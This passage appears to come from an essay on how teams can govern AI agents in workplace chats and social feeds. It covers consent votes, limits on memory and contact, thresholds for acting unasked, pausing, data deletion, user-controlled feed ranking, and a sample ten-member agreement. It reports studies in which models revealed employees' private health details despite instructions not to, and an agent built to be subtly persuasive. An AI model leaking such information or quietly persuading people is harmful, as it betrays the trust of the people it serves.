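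Botender enforces its own voting rule. But at work, employers can install an agent whatever the team thinks, so they have to promise in advance to accept a vote against it. It also helps to start with a trial that ends unless the team votes to renew it, so that members who change their minds don't have to campaign to remove the agent.

### Limiting what it reads and remembers

A team can restrict an agent to certain channels, or to messages addressed to it, and the chat platform can enforce this by denying the agent access to everything else. The agent's memory is harder to control because one memory can concern several people.

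*AIM* (2026) describes a memory system for many users and agents. It labels each memory public or private, and only the user who created a memory can change or delete it. This stops Ruth's agent from overwriting memories Tom created. But if Ruth tells the agent that Tom is drinking again, Tom can't delete that memory because Ruth created it. A team agent needs a rule that also gives rights to the person a memory is about.

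Most memory systems also have trouble with information that belongs to a team. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) acknowledges that its own design can share a lesson with one user or with all users, but not with only the group that needs it.

Telling an agent who shouldn't learn something private doesn't reliably stop the agent from revealing it. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) generated 562 workplace conversations in which a language model answers a question on behalf of an employee. The model's notes about the employee include something private, such as a health condition. In one comparison, the researchers told each model who shouldn't learn the private information. GPT-5.5 still revealed it in 14% of one-to-one conversations and 27% of group conversations. Five smaller models that a firm could run on its own computers each revealed it in more than half of the group conversations.

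Newer models may do better, but the task gets harder as the group grows. Five private facts and 12 colleagues make 60 combinations of fact and recipient, and the model has to get all of them right. Existing privacy defences only partly reduced leaks and made the answers less useful.

The deployer should keep sensitive facts out of the agent's memory. Often the agent needs only their practical consequences. To book a meeting, it has to know that Tom can't stay late on Tuesdays, but not that he has dialysis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents get explicit consent before storing personal information, and that people be able to inspect and delete what agents remember. In a team, consent to store information about Tom should come from Tom, even if Ruth typed it.

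### Limiting whom it may contact

Team Agent's allow list failed partly because it depended on an administrator to set it up and explain it. It would be safer to leave private messages off until each person switches them on, and to have the chat platform block the rest.

This setting covers only messages to Ruth. The agent could still intervene in her relationships by privately suggesting that Tom invite her to lunch. If the team objects to that, it needs a separate rule that the agent makes such suggestions only when both people have agreed to them.

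People also need control over what happens to their private replies. Twelve students tried Spritz, the Discord mediator mentioned earlier, in groups of three. Each group had 15 minutes to divide 10 points between fixing a product's defects, improving its business pitch and doing user research. The students had scripts with different priorities, so they were bound to disagree. When Spritz detected tension, it paused the discussion, privately asked the students for their reasons, and posted an anonymised summary to the group. Removing the names can't have hidden much, since with only three people in assigned roles, everyone could guess who wanted more user research.

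In a workshop afterwards, one student called Spritz "a lubricant for team emotions". Another thought people would concede more readily if the AI did some of the persuading. That can be useful, but the person who concedes may have been right. A third thought that AI shouldn't count as a team member because it can't take responsibility for what it says.

*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* recommends that people be able to review, revise or withhold the AI's version of their private reflections before the group sees it. If Ruth privately writes that she doubts Tom's estimates, she will want to stop a summary that says "some members have concerns about trust". The paper also recommends *negotiable interventions*, in which the AI offers to summarise the discussion or clarify a term, and the team can accept, postpone or dismiss the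 offer.

Both ideas are sensible, but the study didn't test either of them. The researchers analysed only the workshop, not the chats, so the study can't show whether Spritz improved the students' decisions.

### Setting when it may act unasked

Spritz scored the latest ten messages for tension on a scale from 0 to 1 and intervened when the score reached 0.7. The researchers chose that threshold without calibrating it, and the students disagreed about the timing of the interventions. A team should at least be able to see and change such a threshold. It could also choose whether the agent acts only on request, asks first, or acts and tells people later.

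*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 people responded to different levels of initiative by AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted what the paper calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, though they didn't always think those actions reduced their autonomy. A vendor that asks users only whether they feel in control could therefore miss their objections, and would do better to ask about particular actions. In a companion study, *From Whether to How Much* (2025), 272 people considered 23 mundane tasks and most often chose to delegate them partially.

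These studies are about assistants that act for one user. If Ruth lets her team's agent suggest a talk with Tom, she has delegated a small task, but Tom gets a message he never asked for. The agent should therefore ask the people it will affect before it acts.

*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual co-host for video meetings that gives group members some control over when it intervenes. It measured how long each person spoke, then privately asked the quieter ones whether they felt able to contribute and whether anyone's behaviour was inhibiting them. It contacted the host or the most talkative member only if the answers indicated a problem. The study had 68 participants in 12 groups, seven of which used the co-host.

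In the first five meetings with the co-host, the answers triggered only two interventions, one of them because of a typing error. The researchers had deliberately set loose criteria, by which someone talked too much in every meeting. Without the question, the co-host would have corrected somebody in all five.

Almost all the interviewees preferred the co-host to ask first. One worried that a negative answer would make the co-host message her more, which could discourage honest replies. The criticism had little effect because hosts and talkative members explained it away. Groups with the co-host still rated their meetings more highly. Houtti and colleagues had to trigger the interventions by hand in two extra meetings to see enough reactions, so the evidence about asking is stronger than that about intervening.

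Often the team doesn't control these settings. Guru's *Tune how your Slack agent joins the conversation channel by channel* describes a workplace agent that can answer everything in one channel and only direct mentions in another. It says that "Regular users do not configure anything", so somebody else decides how often the agent speaks to them. By contrast, Kuo and colleagues mention Koala, a chatbot whose users could set its proactiveness to high, medium or low. If members disagree about the level, the team could use the lowest one that anybody chooses, since those who want more help can ask for it.

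### Seeing and contesting its conclusions

Ruth can't dispute a conclusion she hasn't seen. If the agent labels her and Tom as "in conflict", both should be able to see the label, the messages that led to it, and who else has read it. Nobody should act on a disputed label until a person has checked it. The vendor has to build this view, and the employer has to give somebody the authority to overrule the software.

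Some systems are too complicated for a team to dispute how they make decisions. The experiment by Koster and colleagues mentioned earlier suggests that a simple rule can sometimes replace such a system and work almost as well. Four players shared a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, an allocator gave them units from the pool, and each player decided how many to keep and how many to put back. Whatever they put back grew by 40%, but an empty pool could never recover.

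The researchers trained an AI allocator to maximise the players' total earnings, studied how it behaved, and wrote a rule that imitated it:

player's allocation = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*,

where *R* is the size of the pool, *c* is what the player put back in the previous round, *C* is what all four put back, and *w* = (*R*/200)²². When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 units, *w* is about 0.32, so roughly a third of the pool goes out in equal shares and the rest rewards people for what they put back. At 100 units, *w* is almost zero and the allocation depends entirely on what people put back.

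The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) describes two comparisons between the rule and the AI. In one, players' earnings didn't differ significantly. In the other, a retrained AI produced slightly higher earnings, but the rule shared them more equally. Players thought the rule was fairer and easier to understand, and they would rather have played with it again. They may have preferred it partly because its results were more equal, not only because they understood it.

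The rule itself wouldn't work for relationships because it needs an exact record of who cooperated, as did the planner in McKee and colleagues' game. Coworkers may also have different goals, whereas all the players wanted to earn money. And the players couldn't change the rule, so understanding it didn't give them control over it.

A team can still use the method of looking for a simpler rule that works nearly as well. Suppose the vendor's agent offers a call whenever its "tension score" passes 0.7. The team could test it against a rule that offers a call when two people have exchanged ten replies in ten minutes. Ruth can do little to dispute a score of 0.74, but she can count replies and show that the simpler rule wrongly flagged a lively chat about lunch.

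### Pausing it

People may like being able to pause an AI agent but hesitate to do so. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs held video discussions with Lisa, a talking agent designed to be subtly persuasive. In one version, Lisa was always present. In another, the pair could send it away and invite it back, and in the third, it stayed in private breakout rooms.

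Most participants preferred the version that let them send Lisa away, but they did so less often than they could have, apparently because they would have had to negotiate it with their partner. They also treated Lisa somewhat like a colleague, partly because they worried how their partner would judge them if they didn't.

Group members should therefore be able to pause the agent without having to discuss it. Anyone could press a button that stops the agent for an hour, and the others would not be told who pressed it. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that an agent could withdraw automatically when people stop engaging with it. This would give teams more time without the agent. The pairs used such time to bring up their own ideas first.

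Keeping the agent in private rooms had a different drawback. Some participants used it to prepare attacks on their partner's position, and one asked for an argument that would "destroy their reasoning". Ruth and Tom might get on worse with a private agent each than with a shared one that both could hear.

A pause also has to stop the agent from reading messages. Otherwise, the agent is only muted and may later bring up something people said when they thought it was off. Members can't tell from the chat whether a silent agent is still reading, so the platform should suspend its access until the pause ends.

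### Removing it and its data

Stored data can remain after an agent is removed from the chat, so the vendor should list every place it keeps the team's data, including memories, summaries and backups, and delete all of the data when the team ends the agreement. A staff representative could then check by reconnecting the agent to an empty channel and asking it about an old conversation. This would reveal a memory store that the vendor had missed, but not a backup.

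Copies are the main obstacle to deletion. If a manager has pasted the agent's account of a quarrel into Ruth's personnel file, deleting the original won't help her. Her messages are also hard to remove from a model that the vendor has trained on them. These problems are easier to prevent than to fix. The employer can ban such copies and refuse any contract that allows training on the team's messages.

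### Choosing who ranks the feed

Ruth and her brother Mark can't vote on how a social network orders the posts they see, but some tools let users change the order. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension for X that lets users raise, lower or ignore each value in a library. The extension silently scrolls through the feed, collects about 70 posts and reorders them before the user sees them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a set of basic human values from cultural psychology and accounts for the trade-offs between them. In its two studies, users could understand how their chosen values affected the feed.

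Such controls may need to be prominent, because people may not notice the effect of ranking. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same Reddit posts in different orders. When a post moved from the top to between sixth and tenth place, the odds that someone would choose to read more fell by about 40%, yet participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice. If Ruth lowers "anger" a little, she may hear much less from Mark than she intended.

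An extension can only reorder posts that the platform has already selected. If X leaves Mark's posts out of the 70, no setting in the extension can restore them. Bluesky, a social network with an open protocol, solves this by letting anyone build a *custom feed* that draws on posts from across the network. Users can browse as many of these feeds as they like.

In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who build them. Bluesky has more than 100,000 such feeds and over 45 million users, or about one feed for every 450 people. The number of feeds shows that many people will build them, but it doesn't measure how many people rely on them. Only three of the 24 creators had at least 10,000 likes, a number equal to about 0.02% of Bluesky's users, though people can use a feed without liking it. Bluesky (2026)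 reports that it grew by nearly 60% in 2025, but we can't tell from that how many people joined for the feeds.

The creators of custom feeds are unpaid, and some pay for their own servers. They get little feedback and lack the detailed data on users' behaviour that Bluesky has. Most custom feeds only match keywords, which works better for finding posts about gardening than for staying in touch with a difficult brother. The feeds can also include people's posts without their knowledge, so Ruth's choice of feed may again affect authors who had no say in it.

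Communities can run their own moderation too. Volunteers on Reddit and Discord set and enforce rules for their own groups. The platform provides the servers, which saves them money but makes them more dependent on it. Bluesky lets independent "labelers" attach labels to posts. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found a few labelers that described posts instead of filtering them out, such as one devoted to Final Fantasy, but these weren't yet widespread. Community moderators can help a gardening group with a persistent bully, but they can't do much for Ruth and Mark, who argue on their own pages.

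All of these tools depend on the platform's cooperation. A company can break an extension by changing its website, and can force independent feeds to shut down by closing its data to outsiders.

### A sample agreement for a team of ten

Suppose Ruth and Tom's team has ten members, including their manager. They could adopt the following agreement, which the employer would also have to sign because it controls most of the settings:

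1. The agent books meetings, finds documents and, on request, helps people talk through a disagreement. It doesn't rate anyone's mood, personality or performance.
2. It starts only if at least eight of us vote for it in a secret ballot. It stops after three months unless eight of us vote to renew it.
3. It reads only messages addressed to it, and only in the planning channel. The team channel is for humans only, and no AI may read it. We post every decision there, so nobody needs the agent to keep up.
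4. It keeps requests and replies for 30 days, and no notes on anyone's health, family, feelings or relationships. Each of us can see, correct and delete what it stores about us.
5. It starts private conversations only with people who have switched them on for themselves.
6. Before it helps with a disagreement, it asks everyone involved. Each person approves whatever it passes on from a private conversation.
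7. Any of us can pause it for a day without giving a name or a reason. It reads nothing while it is paused.
8. Nobody has to use it. Opting out doesn't affect anyone's pay, appraisal, workload or promotion, and nobody may ask for a reason.
9. Nobody may use its records for appraisals, discipline or layoffs. If anyone asks for them, the IT department tells all of us.
10. When it stops, the vendor deletes our data within 30 days and a staff representative checks. If anyone breaks these rules, the IT department switches the agent off until we have voted again.

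Up to two people may have to accept an agent they voted against. Clauses 3 and 8 make this tolerable, because the agent won't read what these people write unless they address it.

### A manager who wants the data

If the manager has to choose someone to lay off and asks the agent who has been complaining, the agent can't tell him, because it hasn't read the team channel and keeps no notes on people's feelings. These clauses work even if he doesn't intend to honour the agreement.

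Clause 9 is weaker because it protects data that have already been stored. If the manager asks for the last 30 days of requests, someone in the IT department has to refuse, perhaps against the wishes of their shared director. He could also ask Ruth to show him her private conversations with the agent, and she might find it hard to say no. Keeping records for one day instead of 30 would leave him much less to ask for.

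The agreement also doesn't hide who has opted out. In a team of ten, the manager will soon notice that Tom never addresses the agent in the planning channel. The team could fix this by letting people send requests to the agent privately.

Finally, although the team channel has no AI in it, the employer may be able to export the chat from an administrator's account and run it through a different AI tool. Clause 3 should explicitly cover exported copies and include a warning to members that a human-only channel isn't confidential.

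### A member who is being bullied

Suppose two senior colleagues ridicule Tom in the team channel most days. The clauses that protect the team from its manager also prevent the agent from detecting this. One of the colleagues could request mediation, which would force Tom either to negotiate with people who are mistreating him or to look uncooperative. The agent's records, which he could use as evidence, disappear after 30 days.

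The team could let the agent read everything, but this would expose all ten members in order to catch two, who could simply carry on in person. Three more clauses would give Tom help that he controls:

11. Anyone can report mistreatment to a named person outside the team and submit any messages or agent records as evidence, despite clause 9. The vendor keeps those records until the case is closed.
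12. The named person can stop the agent from mediating between particular people, without telling the team why.
13. Any of us can start a smaller human-only chat and choose who joins.

Tom still has to report the bullying or find a colleague who will. If he is too frightened, a scanner that detected the abuse would protect him better than this agreement does. The employer could run a separate scanner for threats and repeated humiliation, under the narrow conditions described earlier, and send the results to the named person instead of the manager. The agreement should also state that it doesn't limit the employer's duty to investigate. Otherwise, a manager could use clause 9 as an excuse to avoid dealing with the matter.
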